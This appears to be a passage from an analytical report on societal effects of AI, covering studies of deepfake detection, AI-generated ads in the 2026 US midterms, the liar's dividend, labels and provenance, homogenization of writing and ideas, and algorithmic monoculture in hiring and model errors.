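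These tests may understate how well people can spot fakes. Silent five-second clips leave out much of what a viewer would normally use, and Barrington and colleagues found that longer recordings were easier to judge. They also cite a large study in which people told fabricated political speeches from real ones at least 80 percent of the time. But newer generators seem to make the task harder. Shykula and colleagues' volunteers also judged fakes from two other collections, made largely by altering or animating faces, and recognised 74.5 and 69.8 percent of them. Their accuracy on real clips hardly differed across the three collections.

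Detection software performed poorly on the new clips. Shykula and colleagues tested nine recent detectors, all trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. They scored each detector by the chance that it rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip, so guessing would score 50 percent. The detectors scored between 76 and 94 percent on one of the older-style collections and between 44 and 70 percent on the new clips. When the researchers retrained the best detector on clips from a newer generator, its average score rose from 76 to 82 percent with one generator, barely changed with another and fell with a third.

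Detectors can still pick up traces that people cannot see. Viewers recognised as fake only 25 percent of the clips one generator made from a starting image, and they called real footage fake about as often. Three of the detectors scored 80 to 84 percent on the same clips. A detector could therefore be useful for clips from generators it handles well, but someone checking a clip of unknown origin cannot tell whether it came from one of those generators.

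### AI-made advertising in the 2026 midterms

The spread of convincing synthetic clips is best documented in American political campaigns. By October 11, 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 220 ads made at least partly with AI, with more than $137 million spent on them (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). For the 2024 campaigns, the group had found less than $50,000 in spending. A later total, attributed to the journalism institute Poynter, is $187 million (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). That is still under 2 percent of spending on all campaign advertising, which totals more than $10 billion (Dale Leal, 2026, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*).

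Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reports that only 27 percent of the 220 political ads that used AI carried a notice saying so, and that 81 percent came from Republican advertisers. The true share with a notice is probably lower. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) describes finding such ads by following news reports, searching for disclaimers, and looking out for AI visuals. This method easily finds ads with a disclaimer but may miss an unlabelled ad with one inconspicuous generated shot.

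The $187 million total covers very different uses, so it should not be read as the amount spent on deception. One way to separate them is to ask whether an ad would still work if every viewer knew which parts were generated. A generated handshake in place of a stock clip would work just as well, and so would most open mockery. PolitiFact describes a series by the group Citizens for Sanity in which a lifelike version of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, says that Jesus was a radical feminist while a woman hurries three children past him.

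Other ads are harder to classify. The Republican Party's Senate campaign committee made an AI-generated video of Talarico reading out his own posts from years earlier. The video was labeled "AI-generated" in a corner, in type that The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* calls easy to miss. Viewers who knew that the video was AI-generated would still learn what he wrote, but would not believe that he had recently said it on camera. An ad by Talarico's opponent, Ken Paxton, shows Talarico rewriting the Book of Genesis and finally drawing himself in crayon, wearing a crown. Dale Leal reports that the ad quotes things Talarico had said, but Rogelberg calls the monologue fabricated. Talarico said that his opponents were lying.

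An ad that works only if viewers believe a falsehood is misuse, so it falls outside this report's subject. A clear example of such misuse is the robocall that imitated President Biden before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024 and told Democrats not to vote. The handshakes and the satire are the part of the $187 million that falls within the subject. Viewers also learn from these that lifelike footage of a politician may show something that never happened, and clips from them can circulate without their labels. The notice in Paxton's ad appears at the 20-second mark, so anyone who shares only the first 15 seconds shares an unlabelled clip.

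The effect on voters is uncertain. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, told Rogelberg that voters may be tempted to give up on believing anything. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), Nate Persily of Stanford Law School says that Americans are already losing faith in institutions that tell them what is true, and that AI makes this worse. But Scott Babwah Brennen of New York University told Michigan Public (2026) that AI parody continues a centuries-old tradition of satire, though with more scale, speed and realism, and that political ads usually don't change voters' minds about candidates. All three are expert opinions, not based on any measurement of whether voters trusted real footage less in 2026 than in 2024.

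### The liar's dividend

A person embarrassed by a genuine recording can dismiss it as fake because everybody knows that fakes are possible. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend. In the example of the rumours, when convincing clips appear for only 0.1 percent of false rumours, a politician who says "that clip is fake" is telling the truth 2 percent of the time. When they appear for 5 percent, the ​claim is true 47 percent of the time, which makes a guilty politician's denial more plausible.

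Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether such denials work in *The Liar's Dividend*. In five survey experiments, they showed more than 15,000 American adults real scandals involving politicians, followed by invented responses. Some responses stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, while others blamed opponents and urged supporters to rally. When people read about the scandal, both kinds of false denial raised support for the politician more than an apology or silence did, among opponents as well as supporters. When people saw the scandal on video, the denials were largely ineffective. The denials did not lower general trust in the media in either case.

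The difference between text and video is encouraging, but it may not last. Written reports have always been easy to invent, so denying one was somewhat plausible. The experiments predate Veo 3, Sora 2 and the other generators in the studies above, and people then had good reason to think that video was hard to fake. If viewers come to regard video much as they regard text, denials will probably work against it too. Repeating the experiments with current viewers would test this directly.

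The liar's dividend is a borderline case of harm from AI that works as intended. No user of the system is malicious, so it meets the definition, but the harm also requires someone to lie. That person need not use AI, and politicians called true reports fake long before AI could imitate anyone. It seems fairest to divide the responsibility. The liar is responsible for the lie, but the many synthetic clips that other people made for lawful and harmless reasons make it more believable.

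### Do warnings and labels help?

A general warning that videos may be fake can make people more suspicious without making them better at telling fake from real. Xue and colleagues measured sensitivity, which is how well a person tells generated clips from real ones, separately from the criterion, which is how readily the person calls any clip generated. Participants' average sensitivity was 0.66, on a scale where 0 is guessing, and their criterion was close to neutral. In the standard model, a neutral viewer with that sensitivity recognises 63 percent of generated clips and wrongly rejects 37 percent of real ones. If a warning shifts the criterion by 0.4 towards calling clips generated, without changing sensitivity, the viewer will recognise 77 percent of generated clips but reject 53 percent of real ones. When half the clips are generated, accuracy barely changes, at about 62 percent.

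In everyday viewing, where most clips are real, extra suspicion does more harm. Suppose ten clips in 1,000 are generated and viewers are as accurate as Shykula and colleagues' volunteers. They would call about five of the generated clips fake, along with about 238 of the 990 real ones.

Experiments with actual warnings support this. For *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow warned people about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warnings made participants more likely to think that videos were fake, including real ones, without making them better at spotting manipulated videos. Teaching people about AI may not fix this, since participants in Xue and colleagues' study who rated their own AI literacy higher were also more overconfident.

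A label on a particular clip is better in principle, because it adds information about that clip. Its value depends on how many generated clips carry one. If 27 percent of the 45 false clips in the example had labels, as in the midterm ads, 33 false clips would remain unlabelled, along with the 50 genuine ones. The probability that an unlabelled clip is genuine would rise from 53 to 60 percent, but a viewer who assumed that every generated clip has a label would believe all 33 false ones. Thirty states require some disclaimer on AI content in political ads, according to Greenwood, but Brennen doubts that AI-specific laws make much difference.

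A label saying that AI produced a video also doesn't tell viewers whether its content is true, which is usually what they want to know. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found that labeling headlines as AI-generated made people rate them as less accurate, whether they were true or false. Talarico did write the posts in the Senate committee's video, so a viewer who dismissed the whole video as AI would be wrong about the posts. A more useful label would state which part is invented, such as "Talarico wrote these posts in the past, but he never recorded this video."

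### What provenance records can prove

Provenance records are meant to verify genuine recordings rather than detect fakes. Under the best-known standard, Content Credentials, a camera or phone computes a short code from the file, and any change to the file would change the code. The device then uses a secret key to sign the code along with details such as the time. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and editing software can add its own signed entries. Some generators also mark their output. For example, Google embeds an invisible watermark, SynthID, in videos from Veo 3.

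A valid signature shows that a given key signed the file and that nobody has changed the file since. If the recording device is trustworthy and its key is secure, a forger cannot easily use that key to sign a generated clip. But the signature does not show that the scene was unstaged, that a caption describes it correctly, or that the camera was not filming a screen. A watermark shows that a clip came from a given generator, but a missing watermark shows little, because other generators may not add one and people can try to remove it.

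A missing signature is just as uninformative while most genuine recordings lack one. Suppose a tenth of the 50 genuine clips in the example carry signatures and none of the 45 false ones do. Those five clips are then almost certainly genuine. The chance that an unsigned clip is genuine falls slightly, from 53 to 50 percent. People with genuine but unsigned clips may own older phones, or may have removed the provenance record because it could identify them to a government or an employer. Platforms also often strip these records when someone uploads a file. Provenance records therefore help a news agency that controls its own cameras more than an anonymous witness.

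### Have institutions coped with forgery before?

Some people doubt that any of this is new. People have forged letters and signatures for centuries and retouched photographs since the nineteenth century, and courts and newspapers still use all of them. The philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote argues in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (2023) that trust in recordings has always depended on social practices for making and checking them, and that people who predict a collapse overstate what the technology can do by itself.

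In US federal courts, a party that wants to use a recording must first offer enough evidence that it is what the party claims, often from a witness who was there. In 2023, lawyers for Tesla would not confirm that a recorded interview with Elon Musk was genuine, arguing that he is a frequent target of deepfakes. The judge called the argument deeply troubling and provisionally ordered Musk to answer questions about the statements under oath.

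Corroboration can also restore much of the evidential value that a single clip has lost. Even when false clips appear 5 percent of the time, each genuine-looking clip multiplies the odds of the event by ten. Two clips from independent witnesses therefore raise belief that the event happened from 10 to 92 percent, and three raise it to 99 percent. This works only if the clips are independent. One person with a video generator can produce the same false scene from several angles, so a journalist has to find out who filmed each clip as well as compare what the clips show.

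Courts and large newsrooms will probably still be able to authenticate recordings, as sceptics argue. But their methods take time and money, and recordings used to be valuable largely because they saved people both. A voter who sees a clip two days before an election does not have the months a judge can spend finding out whether it is genuine, and a lone witness who filmed a police beating may have no second recording to support the first. Regina Rini argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020) that recordings also keep ordinary testimony honest, because people speak more carefully when a recording could contradict them.

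## How good writing assistance makes a group's ideas more alike

When many people ask the same AI assistant for ideas, each of them may write something better than before, but the group as a whole may produce less variety. This loss of variety in what a group of people write, think or choose is usually called homogenization.

In an early experiment, people who could request story ideas from GPT-4 wrote stories that were rated more highly but resembled one another more than stories by people who wrote alone. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories for young readers about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. Some wrote alone, and others could request either one idea or up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Access to five ideas raised ratings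 of novelty by 8.1 percent and usefulness, which included how publishable a story seemed, by 9.0 percent. The least creative writers, as measured by a word test, gained most, and the most creative gained almost nothing.

Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma. A writer who accepts a good suggestion gets a better story, while any loss of variety mostly affects people who read many stories. If that loss is a harm, it meets all four conditions for harm from intended operation.

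### Measuring how alike texts are

To measure variety, researchers first use a language model to turn each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The similarity of two vectors **u** and **v** is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| |**v**|)

The usual measure for a group is the average similarity between all pairs of texts. A higher average means less variety.

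Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers with no simple meaning. In a simplified version, each number shows whether a story contains a particular element. Three people write stories about the sea. Ann includes a mutiny, Ben a whale and Carla a storm.

| | Sea | Mutiny | Whale | Storm | Treasure map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Carla | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

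Any two stories share only the sea, and each vector has length √2, so every pair has a similarity of 1/(√2 × √2) = 0.50. An assistant then suggests a treasure map to all three writers. If they all add it, each story becomes richer, but any two now share two elements. Each vector has length √3, so the similarity rises to 2/(√3 × √3) = 2/3, or about 0.67.

The result depends on how many writers accept:

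| Who adds the map | Ann–Ben | Ann–Carla | Ben–Carla | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ann | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Ann and Ben | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| All three | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Ann's map makes the group more varied because nobody else has one. The group loses variety only when nearly everyone takes the same suggestion. As with the thousand firms that adopt identical software, nobody could find this harm by examining one user's work.

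Some researchers instead compare each text with the average vector of all the others. Doshi and Hauser used a scale from 0 to 100 and found that similarity rose by 0.9 points when writers had access to one AI-generated idea and by 0.7 points when they had access to five. Scores among people who wrote alone spanned about 8 points, so each increase was around a tenth of that range.

### AI that supplies ideas and AI that supplies words

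*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, March 2026) used a larger experiment to test whether the loss depends on what the AI contributes. The researchers recruited 318 native and 326 non-native writers of English and preregistered the design, committing to it in advance. Each person wrote four metaphors about experiences such as the most boring class they had ever attended, in the form "It feels like ... This is because ...". Some wrote alone, others saw five AI-generated metaphors with explanations before they began, and the rest wrote their own metaphor and then saw five AI-generated explanations for it.

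The table gives the average similarity of a metaphor to the other metaphors on the same subject.

| | Native writers | Non-native writers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggests metaphors | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI suggests only explanations | 0.426 | 0.409 |

AI-generated metaphors raised similarity among native writers by 0.036 (*p* < 0.001), and by somewhat more among non-native writers. The estimated change with AI-generated explanations was 0.007, which could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.516). Dong and Yakura conclude that people should come up with the ideas and let AI refine how they express them.

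However, the study's design nearly guaranteed the second result. People who received only explanations had written their metaphors before the AI contributed anything, and the comparison covered only the metaphors. When Dong and Yakura included the explanations in the comparison, similarity rose by 0.046 with AI-generated explanations and by 0.028 with AI-generated metaphors. Refinement therefore preserved variety only in the part of the text that the AI did not write. The advice still makes sense if the metaphor matters more than its explanation, but an explanation also contains reasons, so the loss of variety may extend beyond style.

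Without AI, non-native writers produced more varied metaphors than native writers. The difference shrank from 0.024 to 0.006 when AI suggested the metaphors, but this change was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.284).

To measure how much individuals gained, the experiment also had a separate group of 351 people rate the metaphors on scales from 0 to 100. AI-generated metaphors raised scores for aptness and explanation by 3 to 4 points among both native and non-native writers, and scores for novelty and surprise by almost 5 points among native writers. The weakest metaphors improved more than the best ones. AI-generated explanations raised native writers' scores by about 3 points but brought non-native writers no significant gain. Non-native writers, who contributed most to the group's variety, therefore had little reason to choose AI-generated explanations, which preserved that variety.

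Giving writers two AI assistants with different roles might improve their essays without making their ideas more alike. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026), 247 people wrote short essays alone, with one AI assistant, or with two assistants that had different roles, such as finding counterarguments and checking evidence. The average similarity between pairs of key points was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant (*p* = 0.033) and 0.737 with two. Essay quality rose by 0.33 points on a five-point scale with one assistant and by 0.23 with two. These results are promising but not conclusive, because the difference in similarity between one assistant and two narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.065). The two assistants also came from different companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, so the effect could come from using two models or from giving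 them different roles. If models from different companies tend to give similar answers, the roles probably mattered more.

### Why different models give similar answers

A language model learns to predict how text continues, and developers train their models on overlapping collections of text. If writers compare time to a river more often than to anything else, each model will learn that a river is the most likely comparison. Some developers also train on text that other models produced, which passes on those models' tendencies. Common settings for generating text then exclude unlikely words, for example by keeping only the most likely next words that together make up 90 percent of the probability.

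Preference training can narrow the output further. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that get a high predicted reward. In the standard mathematical description, this changes the probability *p* of an answer *y* as follows:

*p*(after) ∝ *p*(before) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β)

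Here *r* is the predicted reward, and β determines how far training can move the model from where it started. Suppose that, before this training, a model compares time to a river in 50 percent of its answers, to a thief in 30 percent and to a weaver in 20 percent. The reward model scores the river 0.2 higher than the others, and β is 0.1. The river's weight grows by a factor of e², about 7.4, and its share rises to 88 percent. The chance that two users get the same metaphor rises from 38 to 78 percent, even if people like all three equally and the 0.2 difference is an error.

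There is some evidence for each part of this account. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, cite a study by Kirk and colleagues in which training on human preferences produced less variety than training on example answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 human ratings for each of several hundred answers and found that reward models' scores correlated less with human ratings among answers that people considered about equally good. This is weak support for the account, because correlations usually fall among cases that differ little. Jiang and colleagues leave open how much each cause contributes.

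### The "Artificial Hivemind" and its re-evaluation

Jiang and colleagues made the best-known case that models converge. They collected 26,000 real chatbot requests with no single right answer. They gave 100 such requests to more than 70 models and got 50 answers to each request from every model. For the 25 models they report in detail, the average similarity between a model's own answers to a request exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Alibaba models produced an identical motto for a self-help page. When all 25 models wrote metaphors about time, the answers appeared to form two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

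Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined this evidence in September 2026, using 15 newer models and 2,150 of the original answers about time, from 43 models. They did not find two clusters. The river appeared in 90 percent of the original answers and the weaver in only 3 percent, with many other comparisons making up the rest. The two clusters had seemed to appear in a two-dimensional picture of the answers, but in the new data such pictures captured only 25 to 41 percent of the variation. Answers about time were also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Still, a single metaphor appearing in nine out of ten answers is strong evidence of concentration, arguably stronger than two equal clusters would have been.

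The criticism of the baseline is more serious. Jiang and colleagues compared their similarity scores with those of answers to unrelated requests, which score only 0.1 to 0.2. But any two sensible answers to the same request share a subject and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore selected pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20 to 32 percent exceeded 0.8. Among all pairs in the original study, 61 percent exceeded 0.8, even with settings meant to increase variety. The original study therefore still shows some convergence, but much less than its own comparison suggested.

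Schaeffer and colleagues also reject the conclusion that developers must fix the problem in training. They found that asking a model to write as a poet known for startling images made its metaphors more varied by their measures and the most common idea less dominant. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, so part of the gain may be in wording. Many people probably never ask for an unusual answer, but a company could add such an instruction to its product for them.

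Neither study tested whether models are less varied than people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but gave up because they suspected that AI had written most of them. Dong and Yakura, who ended sessions in which people kept switching to other browser windows, did compare models with people. They asked three models to write the same metaphors in the role of each of their 644 writers. Every set of AI metaphors was less varied than every human set, including the metaphors people wrote with AI ideas. The most varied model's metaphors had about 75 percent of the variety of those people wrote alone. This supports the main concern raised in *Artificial Hivemind*, at least for short metaphors, though none of these experiments took its answers from the strongest models of late 2026.

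### Has published writing become more alike?

If writing assistance makes people's writing more alike, published texts should become more alike as its use spreads. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, looked for this in all 14,262 papers from 44 years of CHI, the largest conference on how people interact with computers. The 2024 conference was the first whose authors could have used ChatGPT widely.

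Vocabulary became richer between the 2021–2023 and 2024–2026 conferences, with a measure of how long a text runs before its words begin to repeat rising by 19 percent. Kosch and colleagues take this as evidence against homogenization, but the measure covers only variety within each paper. If every author adopted the same large vocabulary, the papers would become more alike even though each used a wider range of words.

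Their count of shared phrases is a better test. For each year, they repeatedly sampled 25 papers and calculated the share of four-word phrases that appeared in more than one of them. The share stayed between 0.37 and 0.41 percent from 2009 to 2020, rose to between 0.42 and 0.45 percent from 2021 to 2025, and returned to 0.39 percent in 2026. The rise was small, began three conferences before AI could have caused it, and disappeared when AI use was probably at its highest. Some wording typical of AI has been just as short-lived. The word "delve" appeared 0.07 times per 10,000 words in 2022, 0.64 times in 2024 and 0.06 times in 2026, perhaps because newer models use it less.

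These results concern one conference, which grew quickly and attracted new authors over the same period. Kosch and colleagues cite a study by Sourati and colleagues of 880,000 texts from many fields, which found instead that AI made style more uniform but left the core content intact. Uneven use may explain some of the difference. Kosch and colleagues also cite an estimate that up to 22 percent of computer science papers showed signs of AI editing by late 2024. In the toy example, the group lost variety only once nearly everyone had accepted the suggestion.

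AI could also narrow which questions scientists study, even if their prose stays varied. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI in their research published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but AI-assisted research covered a range of topics nearly 5 percent smaller. A likely reason is that AI works best on questions with plenty of data, which tend to belong to established fields. The conflict between individual and collective results is the same, but this is not evidence about writing assistants, because the study counts machine-learning methods from long before ChatGPT as AI. Productive scientists may also have adopted AI sooner, which would exaggerate the individual benefit. AI can also attract researchers as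 a subject, and Kosch and colleagues note that CHI's papers have shifted decisively towards it.

### Opinions and reasoning

People can use the same phrases to defend opposite views, so more similar wording does not imply more similar opinions. The best evidence on opinion comes from an experiment described by Kosch and colleagues, in which Jakesch and colleagues gave 1,506 people a writing assistant that favoured one side of a debate. The assistant shifted both what people wrote and what they later said they believed.

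Opinions can shift without becoming more alike. If everybody moves one point towards "agree" on a seven-point scale, and nobody was already at the top, opinions are as spread out as before. They converge only if people on different sides move towards the same position. The experiment shows that an assistant can influence opinions, which would matter a great deal if most assistants leaned the same way, but it doesn't show that ordinary assistants have made the public's opinions more alike.

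Evidence on reasoning is harder to interpret. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini rewrite 1,375 student essays under three different instructions, then had GPT-5 score every version. The variance in how logically an essay's parts connected fell by 68 to 78 percent. After a simple request to improve the essay, the least coherent third rose from 2.09 to 4.07 on a five-point scale, and the most coherent third from 3.49 to 4.12. Variance in depth of argument fell by about half after general requests to improve or rewrite the essay, but nearly doubled after a request to strengthen the argument and add counterarguments. The essays also varied more after rewriting in how many viewpoints they considered.

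No students took part in the rewriting, so the study shows how a model changes essays, not how students think after using one. The scores also measure the form of an argument, not its content. Two essays with equally deep arguments may reach opposite conclusions, and two that each consider three viewpoints may consider the same three. Overall, there is good experimental evidence that AI suggestions make ideas more alike, mixed evidence on wording, and very little on whether people's opinions or reasoning have converged.

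### When less variety is a harm

Some convergence happens because more people get things right. In another experiment by Kumar and colleagues, people practised mathematics problems with an AI tutor and simulated fellow students, and later solved similar problems alone. They answered about 65 percent correctly, against 42 percent for people who had practised without help. More of them therefore gave the same answer, which is harmless because the variety lost was in wrong answers. Agreement on conventions is useful too. If more students learn to connect their paragraphs, their essays become more alike in that respect without losing anything of value.

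Variety matters most when a group is searching for something and needs only one member to find it. Suppose ten people each look for a new treatment, and each distinct idea has an independent chance *p* of working. With *n* distinct ideas, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| | Chance that an idea works | Distinct ideas | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 10% | 10 | 65% |
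| Assistant, some convergence | 15% | 7 | 68% |
| Assistant, strong convergence | 15% | 3 | 39% |

In both rows with an assistant, each person has a better idea than before. The group gains if seven distinct ideas remain but loses heavily if only three do. The experiments found small changes in similarity, which may suggest mild convergence, but nobody can yet convert a similarity score into a number of distinct ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that no such measure has passed a test against human judgement at the scale researchers now use. If AI mostly helps the weakest ideas, as it did with the metaphors, a search that depends on the best idea gains less than the average improvement suggests.

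For fiction and essays, the harm depends on what readers notice. Someone who reads one story a week may benefit from better stories and never notice that they have become slightly more alike, while an editor who reads hundreds probably would. Readers could also lose perspectives that few people hold. An average similarity score can hardly detect this loss, because rare texts contribute little to the average.

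Convergence also makes agreement less informative. If ten reviewers independently praise a manuscript, an editor has strong evidence that it is good, but if all ten asked the same assistant what to think, the editor may have little more than one opinion. The agreement alone doesn't show which happened, so the editor would have to ask how each reviewer reached a verdict.

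## What happens when many organisations decide with the same model

When employers rather than reviewers rely on the same assistant, the loss of independence can decide whether somebody finds a job.

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a qualified applicant with probability 0.2. If they judge independently, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they all use one model that always gives the same answer, the chance is 0.2. Qualified applicants average two wrongful rejections in ten applications either way, but with independent employers nearly all of them get several interviews, while with the shared model four in five get ten interviews and the rest get none. An audit of any one employer would not reveal this difference, because the employer's error rate is the same in both cases.

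Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models that produce similar judgments. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's harvest if everyone plants the same crop. Algorithmic monoculture can do damage even under normal conditions, although the farming comparison suggests that it is dangerous only when something unexpected happens.

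### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hires

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate would be worth the same to either firm, but the firms see only imperfect rankings. Each firm can use its own human evaluator, who judges independently of the other firm's, or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available, and candidates accept the offer they get.

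Under certain conditions, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that leaves two firms worse off when both use it than when neither does. Each firm still does better by using it, whatever the other firm does.

An invented example shows how this happens. Three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0. Rankings follow the Mallows model, in which the probability of a ranking depends on the number *d* of pairs it puts in the wrong order:

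P(ranking) ∝ φ^(−*d*)

A higher φ means greater accuracy. If φ is 2 for the human evaluators and 2.15 for the algorithm, a human ranks the best candidate first 57.1 percent of the time and the algorithm 59.5 percent. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

| | Rival uses a human | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a human | 1.241 | 1.230 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.272 | 1.233 |

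The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms adopt it. Each then gets 1.233, less than the 1.241 each would have got with two human evaluators.

The algorithm raises the average value of the hire from 1.429 to 1.466 for the firm that hires first, but lowers it by more, from 1.054 to 1.000, for the firm that hires second. If the first firm overlooks the best candidate, a second human evaluator may notice, whereas a second firm that uses the algorithm works from the same mistaken ranking. As a result, the best candidate ends up without a job 12.9 percent of the time instead of 11.6 percent.

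The general proof starts with an algorithm that is only as accurate as a human evaluator. A firm whose rival uses the algorithm would then prefer an independent human evaluator. As the algorithm becomes more accurate, it reaches a point where the firm would do equally well with either. At that point, when both firms use the algorithm, each does as well as a firm that uses a human while its rival uses the algorithm. But the firm using a human would do better if its rival also used one, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. Both firms are therefore better off when they both use humans than when they both use the algorithm. This remains true if the algorithm improves slightly more, which makes adopting it strictly the better choice for each firm.

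The proof relies on two conditions. When two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first candidate on either list must be better on average than the second. The firm that hires second must also do better when the first firm uses a less accurate ranking. Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, but not in all others. In the Plackett–Luce model, which builds a ranking from the top down by randomly drawing from the remaining candidates with odds that favour better ones, sharing an algorithm does no harm. Kleinberg and Raghavan also found a case, with 15 candidates and a different pattern of errors, in which a firm does better by sharing its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate independent one.

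The result also disappears once the algorithm is accurate enough. In the example above, it holds only if the algorithm puts the best candidate first between 59.3 and 60.5 percent of the time. Above that range, both firms gain from sharing the algorithm.

The losses in these examples are small, at 0.7 percent in the one above and about 4 percent in one that Kleinberg and Raghavan describe. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg (a different Kleinberg), Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved that any number of firms, each choosing its own source of advice, get at least half the value they could have achieved together. The proof assumes that no hire has negative value and that every source is more likely to order a pair of candidates correctly than wrongly. A loss of half is the worst case, and typical losses are probably much smaller.

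Even a small loss matters because it can occur without a malfunction or an unexpected shock. Each firm has replaced its evaluator with a more accurate one but, like the firms that automate too much, ignores the harm to its rival.

### The same people rejected everywhere

For applicants, the main worry is that the same people will fail everywhere. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures this by dividing the share of people who fail with every decision-maker by the share expected if failures were independent. A ratio of 1 means that such people are no more common than they would be by chance. In the example of the ten employers, the shared model has a ratio of about two million. In the paper's experiments, training models on the same data reliably raised the ratio. Building models for different tasks on one large general model had mixed effects, depending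 on how the researchers adapted it.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million real job applications from 2018 to 2022, using data from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers. Applicants played short online games, and a model trained for the position compared their play with that of the employer's current staff. The game results stayed on file for 330 days, so when people applied again within that time, a different model usually assessed the same data. On average, the models advised against 42 percent of applications, and employers were unlikely to consider those applicants further.

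Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent were rejected from all ten. If applicants had faced an independent 42 percent chance of rejection at each position, the figure would have been about 0.02 percent. This comparison is rough because some positions were more selective than others.

People who apply ten times may do so because they keep failing, which would exaggerate the result. A pymetrics simulation avoids this problem by running 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of the company's models. Everyone passed at least 52 of them. But applicants would have to apply to 25 related positions to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

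None of this shows that the rejections were mistaken. Careful employers who judged independently would also tend to reject the same weak applicants, and the study did not measure who would have done the jobs well. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier experiment with 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms, in which total rejection was about as common as expected by chance. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the experimenters made their applicants about equally appealing, which left employers little to agree on, and because the reanalysis treated similar but not identical résumés as coming from one person.

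### Does changing supplier restore independence?

An employer could try to avoid monoculture by buying its model from a different company. This helps only if the companies' models make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. When two models both answered a question wrongly on one multiple-choice test, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Pairs from the same company agreed only about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Accuracy mattered more, with better models making more similar mistakes even when different companies had built them. This may be partly because the questions that good models still get wrong often include one especially tempting wrong answer.

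Studies of other tasks have also found that different models make similar errors. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

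Changing supplier does make some difference. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested rough numerical estimates, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, and those from different models 0.59. A standard formula converts such a correlation *r* into the number of independent opinions that *n* answers are worth:

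effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Thirty answers from one model are worth 1.1 independent opinions, and thirty from different models are worth 1.65.

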